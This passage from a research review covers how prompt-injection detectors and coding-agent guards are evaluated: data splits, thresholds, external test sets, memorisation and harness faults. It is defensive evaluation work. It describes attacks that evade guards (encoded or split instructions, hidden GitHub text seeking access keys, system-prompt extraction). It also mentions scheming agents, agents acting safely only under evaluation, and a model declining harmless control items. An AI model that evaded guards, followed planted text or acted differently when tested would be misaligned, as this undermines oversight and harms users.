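Fomin trained another classifier on the same activations to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. The activations clearly contain information about the source dataset, but this doesn't prove that the attack detector uses it.

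Fomin then broke the activations down into more interpretable features and compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when a dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight in the worst case. Removing those 14 lowered AUC by only 0.001, apparently because other features compensated for the loss. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

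Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its data sources also failed to close the gap. One of them removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on a dataset of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, so those directions seem to also carry some information about attacks.

Single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap either. The gap averaged 12.5 percentage points on five datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, though that figure may still reflect shortcuts learned from single-class datasets if those stayed in the training data.

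Leaving out a dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from other datasets. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, so the leave-one-dataset-out results for harmless prompts are probably a little too good.

Benchmark builders can prevent the easiest shortcut by taking harmless controls from the same sources as the attacks. If every attack is in an issue and every control is a README, a guard can score perfectly by telling issues from READMEs.

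### Withholding types of attack

The difference between splits was even larger in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, which fine-tuned a small language model on synthetic prompts. The classifier scored 100% on a random tenth of its training pool, where most test prompts began like a training prompt. It scored 75.5% on a separate test set that included three types of attack missing from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages.

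Unlike the other test, the separate test set has new documents and new wording, for both attacks and harmless instructions, as well as new attack types. Attacks make up 66% of it, compared with 48% of the training data, so a detector that called everything an attack would score 66.0%.

The results by category show that most of the 25-point gap comes from a single attack type, encoded attacks. In a repeat of the experiment with almost the same overall accuracy, the classifier caught all 323 attacks of familiar types, even though their documents and wording were new. It also caught 88.1% of the split instructions, a type it had never seen, but only 18.2% of the 300 encoded attacks. The encoded attacks it missed account for about four fifths of its errors, and its accuracy would be about 94% if encoded attacks were excluded.

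The test set isn't especially hard for every detector. A published detector from the security firm ProtectAI scored 93.6% without further training and caught all 300 encoded attacks. It had probably trained on similar ones. But the fine-tuned classifier caught every attack of the familiar types, and ProtectAI's detector missed about a fifth of them.

A better-controlled experiment in the same paper added 24 encoded or split attacks to the training data. On the remaining attacks of those two types plus all the harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. When the test attacks were limited to those that shared no template parts with the 24 examples, the gain was smaller, from 80.6% to 97.6%, because accuracy started higher. By comparison, training on only a quarter of the original data made no clear difference to accuracy on the full test set.

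However, these figures overstate what the classifier learned. The paper also tested it on 100 encoded prompts in new formats, half of them malicious and half harmless. The extra examples raised the share of malicious prompts it caught from 23.3% to 96.0%, but reduced the share of harmless prompts it let through from 92.0% to 9.3%. Overall accuracy fell from about 58% to 53% because the classifier had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of attack. Repositories contain a lot of harmless encoded text, such as checksums and test data, so a classifier that does this would often interrupt ordinary work.

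Withholding more attacks doesn't always make a test harder. Fomin also withheld whole categories instead of single datasets. For harmful requests, this lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the two datasets in that category are very similar and training on one had helped with the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, withholding the rest of the category lowered accuracy by only about one point, and accuracy on one set of email attacks rose by 9.9 points. Datasets in the same category may have little in common, so a benchmark builder can't assume that withholding a category removes all similar attacks from the training data, or that the remaining categories are unrelated to it.

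### Detectors that cope with new attacks

How much a detector loses also depends on what it measures. *The Model's Tell*, whose design of four test sets appeared earlier, trains detectors to spot attempts to extract confidential text. Most versions append a short text to the user's input and measure how probable the language model finds each word of it. Another version measures the last words of the input itself. These are the AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B when the confidential text is its system prompt:

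| What the detector measures | Familiar content and attacks | New content | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last 20 tokens of the input | 0.954 | 0.961 | 0.611 | 0.624 |
| The opening words of the confidential text | 0.967 | 0.925 | 0.921 | 0.923 |
| A general sentence announcing a leak | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.975 |

The detector that reads the end of the input did no worse with new confidential text, but it was only slightly better than guessing with new attacks, presumably because it had learned the wording of particular attacks. The detector based on a general sentence did almost no worse, and its AUC was at least 0.94 in all four tests on each of 11 models.

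These tests are easier than they sound because the new attacks come from the same two collections as the familiar ones. In the system-prompt tests, all the harmless queries come from one collection of factual questions, so the detector could partly be recognising factual questions, much as Fomin's could recognise Enron emails. In the paper, replacing the general sentence with one about planning a weekend trip lowered AUC when everything was new by 0.178 on average, but AUC stayed well above chance, so some of the signal probably has nothing to do with leaks.

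In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that withholding attack families made almost no difference to their detector, AdvGuard, which looks for series of queries that together extract a system prompt. AdvGuard links similar queries into a graph, then classifies the graph by its shape and the strength of its links. The team withheld each of four attack families in turn and tested on about 2,000 graphs per family, half of them attacks. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the attacks from the withheld family, and it raised no false alarms.

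This is good evidence that a detector can generalise from some attack programs to others. But the four programs tend to send many variations on the same request, which is the pattern AdvGuard looks for, so a new attack family can use different wording and still produce a familiar graph. The harmless prompts also appear to come from the same sources in training and testing, although none are repeated.

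The make-up of the test affected the results more than withholding a family did. In the main experiment, Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary queries at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of the harmless queries. The test on withheld families alone would overstate how well the detector performed on this more realistic stream of queries.

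### Unseen projects and newer vulnerabilities

For a coding agent, a new repository is the closest equivalent to a new dataset. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) tested vulnerability detectors on projects that were not in their training data. It contains 30,637 Java methods from more than 700 projects. About 17% of the methods are vulnerable, and the rest are repaired versions and other harmless methods.

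Szolnoki and Antal fine-tuned four small models under several splits. In the date split, the models train on vulnerabilities published before 2023 and are tested on those published from July 2023 onward. Another split withholds whole families of weakness from training. The models are scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged methods that are vulnerable) with recall (the share of vulnerable methods that the detector flags).

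| Split | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeBERT | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.343 | 0.422 | 0.341 |
| Unseen projects | 0.298 | 0.256 | 0.000 | 0.062 |
| Later dates | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.335 |
| Withheld weakness families | 0.345 | 0.159 | 0.118 | not reported |

UniXcoder had the best score on the random split, 0.446, but fell to 0.298 on unseen projects. Flagging every method as vulnerable would score nearly the same, about 0.29 if 17% of the test methods are vulnerable.

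Szolnoki and Antal's results only loosely match the drop of 15 to 40 points that other researchers found for C and C++, though they write that their results reproduce it. UniXcoder lost 14.8 points and GraphCodeBERT 8.7. CodeBERT and DeepSeek-Coder lost more, but their very low scores depend on the threshold for flagging a method.

No split was hardest for every model. UniXcoder did better on withheld weakness families than on unseen projects, while GraphCodeBERT did better on unseen projects. DeepSeek-Coder scored 0.335 on later vulnerabilities, barely below its 0.341 on the random split. The same projects can appear on both sides of a date split, which might make that split easier, but none of the other three models benefited. Each model has only one score per split, so DeepSeek-Coder's result could also be due to chance or a lucky choice of threshold.

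The benchmark also has a split meant to exclude near-duplicates, but at the chosen similarity level it was equivalent to the random split. It therefore can't show how much near-duplicates contribute to the high scores on the random split.

Szolnoki and Antal also used publication dates to check whether models could have seen the test vulnerabilities in pretraining. They compared the date of each vulnerability in the date-split test set with each model's training cutoff, and counted a vulnerability as "clean" if it was published after the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 could have memorised 59% of the test set, which was published before its cutoff. They scored eight larger models on a sample of 200 methods, then again on only the clean part of that sample.

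If memorised answers had raised the scores, the models should have done worse on the clean part. Six of the eight did better, including GPT-4o (0.488 to 0.528) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.444 to 0.480). DeepSeek-v3 fell from 0.302 to 0.286, although all four of the strongest models improved according to the paper's text. CodeLlama stayed at 0.331, as expected for a model whose training data ends just as the test period begins.

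This is weak evidence against memorisation. If the sample is representative, Claude's clean part has about 80 methods, about 14 of them vulnerable, and one extra detection would raise F1 by about 0.04. Newer vulnerabilities may also be easier to spot, and the publication date is an imperfect guide because vulnerable open-source code is usually public before anyone reports the flaw. The audit still takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, and an attack benchmark could run the same audit using the date each payload first appeared online.

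### What happens at a fixed threshold

CodeBERT's F1 on unseen projects was zero because it gave no vulnerable method a score above 0.5, the default threshold. It still ranked the methods as well as UniXcoder did. Precision averaged over all thresholds was 0.347 for CodeBERT and 0.346 for UniXcoder, while a random ranking would score about 0.17. With a lower threshold, CodeBERT's F1 would probably have been similar to UniXcoder's. A team can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on repositories outside both the training and test sets, and by reporting a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold beside the main score.

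In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied the same problem in three published injection detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta's Prompt Guard 2 family. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the harmless prompts in one collection, then kept it fixed for other kinds of data, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. The detectors missed 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the data.

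The detectors also gave the attacks they missed an average probability of being harmless between 0.99 and 1.00. The thresholds could explain some of this, since a threshold of 0.01 would guarantee at least 0.99 for every miss. With scores this high, an operator can't find the missed attacks by sending only borderline cases to a person for review.

Calibration error, a standard measure of confidence, did not reveal this. It is the average gap between the predicted probability of an attack and how often attacks occur. For a Prompt Guard model tested on harmful instructions hidden in documents, the error was low overall, at 0.06, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The test contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that gave every item a score of zero would have an overall error of only 0.07.

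Biswas proves that *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* items can add at most *m* ÷ *N* to the overall error. As attacks get rarer, the overall error therefore becomes a weaker measure of whether the detector can find them. Attack benchmarks should report confidence separately for attacks and harmless items.

A controlled experiment by Biswas suggests why the detectors missed so much. It varied the wording of the injected instruction (harmful or innocuous) and its setting (alone or inside a document). The detectors responded to harmful wording rather than to the presence of an injected instruction. A guard with the same weakness would often miss planted instructions that look like routine maintenance, so a test set should contain plenty of them.

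### When a team tunes only a few settings

*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss in performance on tasks that were set aside. Its method chooses the most secure of several programs that a model has written for the same task. An auditor model reads each program twice, once with instructions for a security review and once with instructions for a style review. The method then measures how much less likely the auditor is to repeat each piece of code in the security review than in the style review. This involves no training, but the team used 70% of its 899 tasks to choose a few settings, such as the wording of the instructions and the scoring formula, and then froze them.

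SPLASH picked a secure program more often than a random choice would, by 21.6 percentage points on all tasks and 19.9 points on the 30% held out from tuning. Because the first figure includes the held-out tasks, the advantage on the tuning tasks alone works out to about 22.3 points. The advantage therefore fell by about 2.4 points on the held-out tasks. The margin of error on that drop is roughly 6 points either way, so the true drop could be zero or as much as 8 points.

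One would expect a small loss, since choosing a few settings uses far less information from the tuning data than training a classifier does. But the held-out tasks were also much like the rest. A single benchmark supplied 91% of the tasks, and the team split them by a hash of each task's identifier, which doesn't keep related tasks together.

Overall, SPLASH picked a secure program 74% of the time, while simply asking the auditor whether each program was vulnerable did so 73% of the time. On the held-out tasks the order reversed, with SPLASH at 71% and the simple question at 72%. Both methods clearly beat chance, but these results give no reason to prefer SPLASH for choosing programs. Its advantage is that it can also point to the suspicious line.

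### From guards to coding agents

These experiments do not show how much a poor split would distort an agent's attack success rate, because an agent may ignore a planted instruction that the detector missed. Biswas partly addressed this by giving the injected documents to two small open models and checking whether they followed the planted instructions. The detectors had missed most of the attacks that worked. But the models only had to summarise a document, not edit a repository or run commands.

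A comparable experiment with a coding agent would tune the guard twice from scratch and test both versions on the same scenarios. The first tuning set would include other scenarios from the test repositories. The second would match it in size and mix of threat classes but include nothing from those repositories. Any difference in attack success beyond chance would then come from the overlap in repositories. The experiment would also need harmless tasks to check whether false alarms differ.

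Detecting a rise in attack success from 10% to 20% would take about 200 independent scenarios for each guard, according to the power formula given earlier. Somewhat fewer might be enough because both guards face the same attacks, but more would be needed if scenarios share a repository.

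## Tests on unseen repositories and independent collections

External validation means testing a finished system on an external set, whose repositories and authors played no part in building or tuning the system. In *JavaVulBench*, every detector scored lower when tested on held-out projects from the same collection, and cases from other authors can be even harder.

### What has to be new

Whether a test set counts as new depends on the claim being tested. Developers may claim that their guard works in unfamiliar projects, on other people's attacks or in another programming language, and each claim needs a test set that is new in that respect.

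| What is new | What the test can show | How it can be less new than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | whether the system relies on particular projects' files and commands | a repository may be a renamed copy of a familiar one |
| Authors | whether it copes with attacks that other people think of | the new authors may have copied a public list of payloads |
| Task sources | whether results hold for other kinds of work | two benchmarks may take their tasks from the same third one |
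| Carriers | whether it handles hostile text in unfamiliar places | the wording may be the same as in the old carrier |
| Languages | whether it relies on English or on one language's tools | a translated attack keeps the original's structure |
| Dates | whether a model could have seen the case in training | a new issue can contain an old payload |

A count of repositories can overstate how many independent attacks a test set contains. Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks in the READMEs of four GitHub repositories, but two of these were renamed copies of the other two. One account also filed the same hostile issue in eleven of its own repositories. A test set made from those issues would contain eleven unseen repositories but only one attack by one author.

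If a team can use only one external test set, everything in it should be new, since that is what users will face. A low score on that set can have many causes, so smaller sets that each change one property can help identify the cause.

### A protocol for external validation

The team writes down which cases qualify before anyone runs the system on them. The criteria might specify public Go and Rust projects that appeared after the model's training cutoff and have a passing test suite and at least one closed bug report. The test cases might then be drawn at random from all the projects that qualify. People outside the tuning team should make the draw and write the attacks.

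The plan also fixes the main comparison and the number of repositories. If attacks succeed about 20% of the time and each repository gets five attacks, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 15 repositories when outcomes within a repository have a correlation of 0.05, and about 26 when the correlation is 0.28. These are the two correlations used earlier.

Next, the team freezes the system, including the model version, harness, prompts, permissions and every threshold, so that nobody can pick the settings that look best after seeing the external results. Even a small change to a threshold can greatly change how a guard performs. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that screens shell commands before an agent runs them. In a version without a judge model, lowering one threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands it caught from 75.9% to 96.8%,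 but also raised the share of harmless commands it blocked from 1.8% to 23.1%.

The team then runs the test once. It can debug the harness beforehand on repositories outside the test and run each scenario several times if the plan says so, but it can't fix the system and try again. Morph, which sells tools and model access for coding agents, reports that a participant in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, asked the operator not to publish a score of 570 out of 731. The participant's reason was that the run was not a proper held-out test. Seven solutions had been written after the participant failed the same tasks, which could have added at most one percentage point to the score. More seriously, 371 results contained traces that matched public tests or later versions of the projects.

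Some projects won't build and some runs will crash, and these failures are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 10 of 100 planned scenarios crash and attacks succeed in 12 of the other 90, a rate of 13.3%. The rate for all 100 would have been between 12% and 22%, depending on how the ten crashed scenarios would have turned out. The report should give that range and the reason for each exclusion. Nakibly and Babo provide a good example, publishing the number of items left after every step, from 142.7 million down to 2,281.

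Finally, the external set needs attack-free controls from the same repositories, including the same tasks without the payload and harmless content that resembles an attack. Without them, an agent that can't navigate unfamiliar code looks secure because it never reaches the payload. *AgentBouncer* tested a fixed policy that denied every action its rules didn't cover. None of the 340 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its attack-free tasks, compared with 72.9% under the full version of the guard.

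### CARE on its own data and on outside data

CARE's evaluation follows parts of this protocol. Liu and colleagues collected 1,862 shell commands and split them into 1,313 for tuning and 549 for the internal test, keeping related commands together. They froze the thresholds, then tested CARE on three outside sets of dangerous commands. The first comes from GTFOBins, a catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that an intruder can misuse. The second contains disguised versions of 50 dangerous commands, and the third contains snippets from Exploit-DB, an archive of published exploits.

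The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The detection rates for the outside sets are calculated from the published F1 scores, false-positive rates and numbers of commands. The pattern matcher is a simple comparison system with 22 fixed rules.

| Test set | Dangerous and harmless commands | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands blocked | CARE's F1 | Pattern matcher's F1 | F1 for blocking everything |
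|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 220 and 329 | 75.9% | 0.9% | 85.64 | 29.46 | 57.2 |
| GTFOBins | 69 and 69 | 59.4% | 13.0% | 68.91 | 51.61 | 66.7 |
| Disguised commands | 250 and 250 | 88.8% | 11.6% | 88.62 | 56.16 | 66.7 |
| Exploit-DB | 123 and 123 | 53.7% | 8.1% | 66.33 | 81.52 | 66.7 |

The last column shows why F1 scores from these sets aren't directly comparable. Dangerous commands make up 40% of the internal set and 50% of each outside set, so a guard that blocks everything scores 57.2 on the internal set and 66.7 on the others. CARE scores 66.33 on Exploit-DB, slightly below a guard that blocks everything. CARE is more useful than such a guard, but F1 doesn't count harmless commands that a guard correctly allows.

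Class balance doesn't explain the lower scores. If the outside sets had the internal set's class mix, CARE would score about 66.4, 86.1 and 64.7 on them, so adjusting for this makes the drops slightly larger.

The difference matters more when attacks are rare. Liu and colleagues give the example of 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous. At its internal rates, CARE would catch 76 of the dangerous commands and wrongly block about 90 harmless ones. At its Exploit-DB rates, it would catch 54 and wrongly block about 805.

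That second figure may be too pessimistic. The harmless commands in the outside sets come from NL2Bash, a public collection of shell commands with English descriptions, which also supplied 299 of the 329 harmless commands in the internal set. The team removed exact copies of commands it had already used, so near-copies may remain. It also chose 170 of the 547 commands in the outside pool because they look dangerous, which probably explains much of the rise in false alarms. The team drew the three samples, totaling 442 commands, separately from that pool, so many commands probably appear in more than one sample.

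The outside sets therefore test CARE on harder harmless commands, but not on harmless commands from a new source. The paper's one check of the latter used 300 single-step tasks from another collection, and CARE blocked only one command.

The dangerous halves of the three tests also differ in how independent they are of CARE. Of CARE's 139 rules, 31 come from GTFOBins, and the GTFOBins test uses other programs from the same catalogue. Removing those 31 rules lowered the internal F1 by only 0.30 points but had a larger effect on the GTFOBins test, so the shared source helped CARE there. The disguised commands come from only 50 seeds, and CARE includes a step designed to undo common disguises. Exploit-DB is the most independent of the three because it supplied none of the rules, and CARE caught the smallest share of dangerous commands on that test.

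On Exploit-DB, the pattern matcher caught 86 of the 123 dangerous snippets and wrongly blocked two harmless commands, while CARE caught 66 and wrongly blocked ten. Liu and colleagues attribute this to stock destructive commands that often appear in published exploits. One of their examples deletes a temporary file, so the matcher may sometimes be reacting to ordinary clean-up code. The matcher caught only 17% of the dangerous commands in the internal test, so it is not a better guard overall. But without its Exploit-DB result, CARE's low score there would have suggested that the snippets are hard to detect.

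A fourth test cast doubt on CARE's use of a judge model, which the internal results had supported. The full version of CARE sends borderline commands to the judge, and on the internal set this reduced wrongly blocked commands from six to three without missing any more dangerous ones. The team then tested CARE with and without the judge on 600 attack commands generated by a language model. With no guard, 74.8% of the commands ran successfully. CARE lowered this to 37.3% without the judge and 52.5% with it. The judge was the same model that had written the attacks, which may have made it more likely to allow them.

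### Collections with common ancestors

The 600 commands in the fourth test aren't fully independent of CARE's tuning data either. The model generated them from attack descriptions in RedCode-Exec, which also supplied 71 of the 220 dangerous commands in the internal test set.

AgentBouncer's attack goals also come from RedCode-Exec, so testing CARE on them would involve new repositories, carriers and tasks but familiar kinds of harm. AIShellJack would be no better as an external set, because its payloads come from Atomic Red Team, which supplied another 137 of CARE's 220 dangerous commands. RedCode-Exec and Atomic Red Team together account for 208 of the 220, or 95%.

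A guard's results can look too good when its rules and the test attacks come from the same source. *AgentBouncer* compares its guard with others, including AgentSpec, whose rules directly encode patterns from RedCode-Exec. AgentSpec let 28.8% of the attacks succeed, a figure the paper calls optimistic because the rules might miss other ways of causing the same harm. To avoid the same problem, AgentBouncer's own fixed rules do not explicitly deny the known targets in the attack set.

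A benchmark builder can trace each payload, goal, task and repository to its original source and report separate results for cases that share a source with the tuning data. AgentBouncer's adapted goals are less closely related to CARE's data than exact copies would be, so their shared source matters less. A guard's developers can also leave one source at a time out of the tuning data, as Fomin did with whole datasets. For CARE, that would mean tuning without any RedCode-Exec commands and then testing on them.

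When several benchmarks draw on one source, good results on all of them are closer to one confirmation than to several.

### Public repositories and what models remember

A repository that is new to a guard's developers can still be in the model's training data. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real GitHub issues, has been public since late 2023, and according to *SWE-rebench* (2025), developers often tune their agent software on parts of it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites an OpenAI test in which every frontier model tested could reproduce the reference fix or the exact problem details for some of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench.

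AgentBouncer's harmless tasks come from SWE-bench Verified. The paper argues that memorisation inflates task success equally for all the guards, since the same model does the work each time. This makes sense for comparing guards, but the success rates themselves may be too high. Memorisation could also make attacks look less effective, because an agent that remembers a fix may read fewer files and so be less likely to come across the payload.

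The company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to reduce this problem. It has 1,865 tasks in three sets. The repository counts for each set come from *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), and the task counts come from its results page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.

| Set | Tasks | Repositories | Who has the tasks | Top score on Scale's boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public projects | anyone | 61.5% |
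| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public projects | Scale | not published |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale | 51.5% |

The public and held-out projects have licences that may deter companies from training on their code, but nothing prevents it. Only the commercial set consists of code that was never public.

In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the public board with 61.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9%. For the commercial set, Morph's copy of the September standings lists 51.5% for Muse Spark 1.1, 43.4% for GPT-5.4 and 47.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Many newer models have no entry on either board. Morph lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but developers report such scores from their own harnesses, so they aren't comparable with Scale's. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* avoids this problem on the public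 set by running every model in the same harness.

GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the commercial set than on the public set, well beyond the margin of error of about 7 points. Opus 4.6 scored 4.8 points lower, which could be chance. Memorisation may account for some of GPT-5.4's drop, but the commercial code may also be harder. The held-out set could help separate these explanations, because its projects are of the same kind as the public ones, but Scale does not publish the results. A model that scored lower there than on the public set would probably have benefited from exposure to the public tasks.

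A change in test settings can also look like a failure to generalise. Morph's table shows GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial set, a gap of 27 points. When Scale first compared the sets, GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%, a gap of 8 points. The higher public score probably comes from a later run with looser limits on cost and number of steps.

Newly written tasks are another remedy. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has experts write original tasks, keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private and checks for similarity with 93 public datasets. An attack benchmark would need to do the same for its payloads, since a private repository doesn't help much if the attack comes from a public library of attacks.

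### Field evidence from GitHub

Benchmark builders have to guess which attacks and harmless look-alikes an agent will meet, but the November 2026 study by Nakibly and Babo replaces some of the guesswork. Besides the 43 attacks mentioned earlier, their search found far more harmless text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent still receives. Two language models filtered the results, a program removed text copied from projects' own templates, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items. This left 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI agents, in 435 repositories.

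| Purpose | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | a note that an agent has claimed an issue |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | a request to write reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | a request to leave a section for a person to fill in |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | a request to reveal access keys |

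Only 2% of this text was hostile, so a benchmark's harmless half should contain many hidden instructions of the other three kinds. Ordinary bug reports alone would not test for the mistakes that the study's own filter made. The second model labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were, and it mislabelled 11 real attacks as attempts to steer an agent's writing. Discussions of prompt injection can also be mistaken for attacks. When Nakibly and Babo tried a keyword search, 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false alarms, including 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks.

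A sample of 100 look-alikes that matches the study's proportions would include about 68 coordination notes, 17 attempts to steer writing and 15 restrictions. The builder should limit how many come from any one project, since five projects account for 56% of the coordination notes. The sample also needs a date, since the rate of hidden text aimed at agents more than doubled between June and September 2026, mostly because more projects began using it to coordinate their agents.

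The study also shows that the text alone may not reveal whether an instruction is hostile. A project's maintainers can tell their own agent to skip an issue, but the same words from a stranger may be an attack. Scenarios should therefore include the relationship between the instruction's author and the project, in a form the agent or guard can see. A useful test would include the same note twice, posted once by a maintainer and once by an outsider.

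Using the 43 attacks to set class weights is harder. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets (44%), sixteen to use the agent for a side job (37%) and eight to forge its verdict, for example by having an issue approved (19%). But eleven of the side jobs are the identical issues from one account, and counting these once changes the shares to 58%, 18% and 24%. Even if all 43 attacks are counted separately, the Wilson interval for the share that tried to steal secrets runs from 30% to 59%. The study didn't cover code, commit messages or rule files, so it can't be used to set weights for carriers.

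The figures do show gaps in existing benchmarks. Every attack in CIPR aims to steal a secret, which is the most common goal in the field, but none tries to forge a verdict. Seventeen of the 43 attacks targeted agents that sort incoming issues, a job that a benchmark of bug fixes doesn't test.

Nakibly and Babo also replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools, which amounts to a small external test. As a control, they reran every item with the hidden text removed. Eight attacks succeeded against OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and none against the other four models, although no successes in 43 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 8%. Theft, the most common attack, succeeded in four of its nineteen attempts against gpt-5.6-luna, while forged verdicts succeeded in four of eight.

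Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and it still didn't answer six of them in the control runs, where the hidden text had been removed, so some of the resistance also made the model less useful. Each model gave only one response per item, so the replay can't show how a longer attack would have gone.

### Realism and signs of a test

Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 34 use simplified sandboxes and only five use full containers or live systems. None of the 40 has been checked against records of real incidents. Li and colleagues warn that agents can look safe in simple environments because they lack the ability to do harm. They compare unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of vulnerable tasks in one realistic benchmark with a 23.9% failure rate in a simulated one, but this evidence is suggestive at best because the tasks and models differ.

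Li and colleagues describe a study of scheming (agents covertly pursuing their own goals) in which removing a single tool lowered the rate from 59% to 3%. A coding benchmark that leaves out a tool found in real deployments could be wrong by a similar amount.

Test data often contains obvious clues. CARE's data, for example, includes a server with "attacker" in its name and a path to the folder of the Atomic Red Team test library. A guard can learn to spot such names, and a model can infer from them that nothing real is at stake. Real attackers are more careful and usually put the payload after a plausible bug report. Nine of the 43 attacks on GitHub named the target agent's actual tools or output fields.

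A model may recognise a test even without such clues. The OpenAI result in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows that frontier models can reproduce exact details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks, so they could probably recognise those tasks as part of a benchmark. It doesn't show that models behave differently when they recognise a test. The risks surveyed by Li and colleagues include agents that behave safely during evaluation but not in deployment, which would make test results too optimistic. Results could also be too pessimistic if a model obeys a planted instruction because it assumes the test is harmless.

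Builders can measure this effect by making two versions of each scenario that differ only in their test clues. If attack success differs between them by more than chance, the agent is responding to the clues. Builders can also show finished run records to a separate copy of the model and ask whether each came from a test, since asking the agent during the run would reveal that it is being tested. Some of the records should come from real work, because otherwise a model that always answers "test" would be right every time.

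### Whether benchmarks rank systems alike

The comparison by Li and colleagues, described earlier, found almost no agreement among four safety benchmarks on how to rank models (W = 0.10). Its AgentDojo column looks suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, though both benchmarks test prompt injection. Grok 4.20, the least safe model on two of the other benchmarks, appears to be the safest on AgentDojo.

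Li and colleagues argue that the three models really are vulnerable, because capable agents follow all instructions and the rankings are consistent across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring error would produce equally consistent rankings. The paper calculates attack success as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score. If that score already counts successful attacks, all the attack success results are reversed.

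Reversing the AgentDojo column would change the conclusion. For the 11 models with complete results, W recalculated from the paper's rounded scores is about 0.19 with the column as published and about 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01) with it reversed. InjecAgent adds little in either case because ten of the 11 models scored zero on it. Until someone checks the AgentDojo scoring, the study is poor evidence that safety benchmarks disagree.

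CARE also compares 11 guards, two of them versions of CARE itself, on one internal and three outside sets. The rank correlation between F1 on the internal set and F1 on an outside set is 0.59 for the disguised commands, 0.31 for GTFOBins and −0.12 for Exploit-DB. With so few guards, none of these correlations is statistically significant. Some of the disagreement probably comes from using F1, which favours guards that block too much when the sets are evenly balanced. IBM's Granite Guardian ranks third on Exploit-DB even though it blocked 57% of the harmless commands.

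CARE ranks first on the internal set, second on the disguised commands, sixth on GTFOBins and tenth on Exploit-DB. An average over the four sets would hide these differences, so developers should publish the result for each set with its detection and false-positive rates.

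## Audits of attack delivery, scoring and reproducibility

Keeping tuning and test scenarios apart prevents leakage, but the score is still wrong if the harness fails to deliver the payloads or the oracle counts the wrong events. For example, an agent can appear to resist every attack when none of them reached it. These faults are easy to miss because the test still runs to the end and produces a believable percentage.

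### Four faults in one benchmark

In September 2026, Shaw published an audit of one benchmark for agents that use email, files and a database. It found four faults.

The first was in delivery. The harness planted a payload only if a free-text field describing its location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning, so 39 of the 43 payloads never reached the agent, but the harness counted all 43 runs as attacks. In those 39 runs, the agent saw only the default content that all scenarios shared, so the benchmark mostly tested one crude payload repeatedly.

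The second fault was in the success rule, which counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever it used the tool for. If the user asks for a list of suppliers and the payload asks for their bank details, both requests need a database query, so an agent that ignores the payload and only lists the suppliers still counts as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs under two rules. Attacks succeeded in 56 runs (21.7%) when the rule checked the tool name alone, and in 3 runs (1.2%) when it also checked the arguments passed to the tool.

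Third, the benchmark counted failures against guards that hadn't caused them. Many harmless tasks referred to files that didn't exist in the shared environment, and when the agent couldn't find them, the benchmark recorded a false alarm by the guard. It did the same when a model couldn't use tools at all. The clearest sign of this error was that agents with no guard had a high false-alarm rate.

Shaw's correction lowers the false-alarm rate from 10.3% to 6.7% over 282 harmless runs, but it doesn't fully solve this problem. The corrected harness still gives a rate of 7.7% for a frontier model with no guard, because it counts as a false alarm any harmless task in which the agent didn't use all the required tools. With a judge model as the guard, the rate is 11.5%, a difference of two tasks out of 52. It would be clearer to count only the tasks in which the guard blocked a legitimate action.

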